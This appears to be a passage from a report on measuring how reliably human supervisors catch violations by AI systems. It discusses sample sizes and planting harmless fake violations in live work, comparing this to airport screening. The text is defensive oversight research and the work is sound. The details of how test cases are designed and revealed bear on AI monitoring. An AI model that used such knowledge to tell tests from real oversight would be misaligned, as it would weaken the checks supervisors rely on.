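With the ordinary bonus, expertise adds 12 points, rarer violations subtract 16, and the remaining differences between a study and live work subtract 9. The bonus helps in every setting, but less than half as much in live work as online.

Few companies have enough supervisors to estimate that last gain. With 50 people per group and eight errors each, the standard error of the estimated gain would be about 5.4 points, too large to detect a gain of three points. But the same 100 people would be enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within about five points. It therefore makes sense to compare interventions using large online samples and to measure the overall detection rate using a smaller number of real supervisors.

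### Planting errors in live work

The most direct way to measure that level is to plant known errors in people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Suppose 20 supervisors each review 500 actions a day and the company plants one violation per 1,000 actions, which makes ten a day, or 200 in 20 working days. If 1% of actions are already violations, the planted ones raise the rate only to 1.1%, which should hardly affect how alert people are. If verdicts by the same supervisor have a correlation of 0.2, a measured detection rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

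A planted error must not be able to cause harm. Airport screening is a good precedent because the fake weapon appears only on the screener's display. Anthropic similarly changed only the text of the request, so approving it did not run anything dangerous. The planted case also needs invented names and data, and the system should intercept the supervisor's response before it reaches a customer or locks somebody's account.

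Catching a planted error can cause trouble too, since a supervisor may call in colleagues to investigate something that never happened. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as the supervisor flags the error. This weakens the measurement, because supervisors learn how often tests occur and may then object more or less readily. Tests also take time away from real cases, which is a reason to run few of them and to suspend them in an emergency.

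Supervisors should know in advance that their work will sometimes include tests, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, in which case the results will overstate how well people oversee AI in workplaces without tests. This bias disappears if the company keeps testing permanently, as airports do, because the tests then measure supervisors under their normal working conditions. A more serious risk is that supervisors will assume real alarms are probably tests and respond slowly. They should therefore treat every alarm as real until the system reveals that it is a test.

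Ten planted errors per person are too few to judge individuals, though managers will be tempted to use the scores that way. Someone who catches 40% of errors on average has about a 5% chance of catching at most one of ten. Among 20 such supervisors, one would probably look incompetent through bad luck. Before the first test, the company should agree to use the results to assess the system of supervision and to keep individual scores out of decisions about pay and dismissal.
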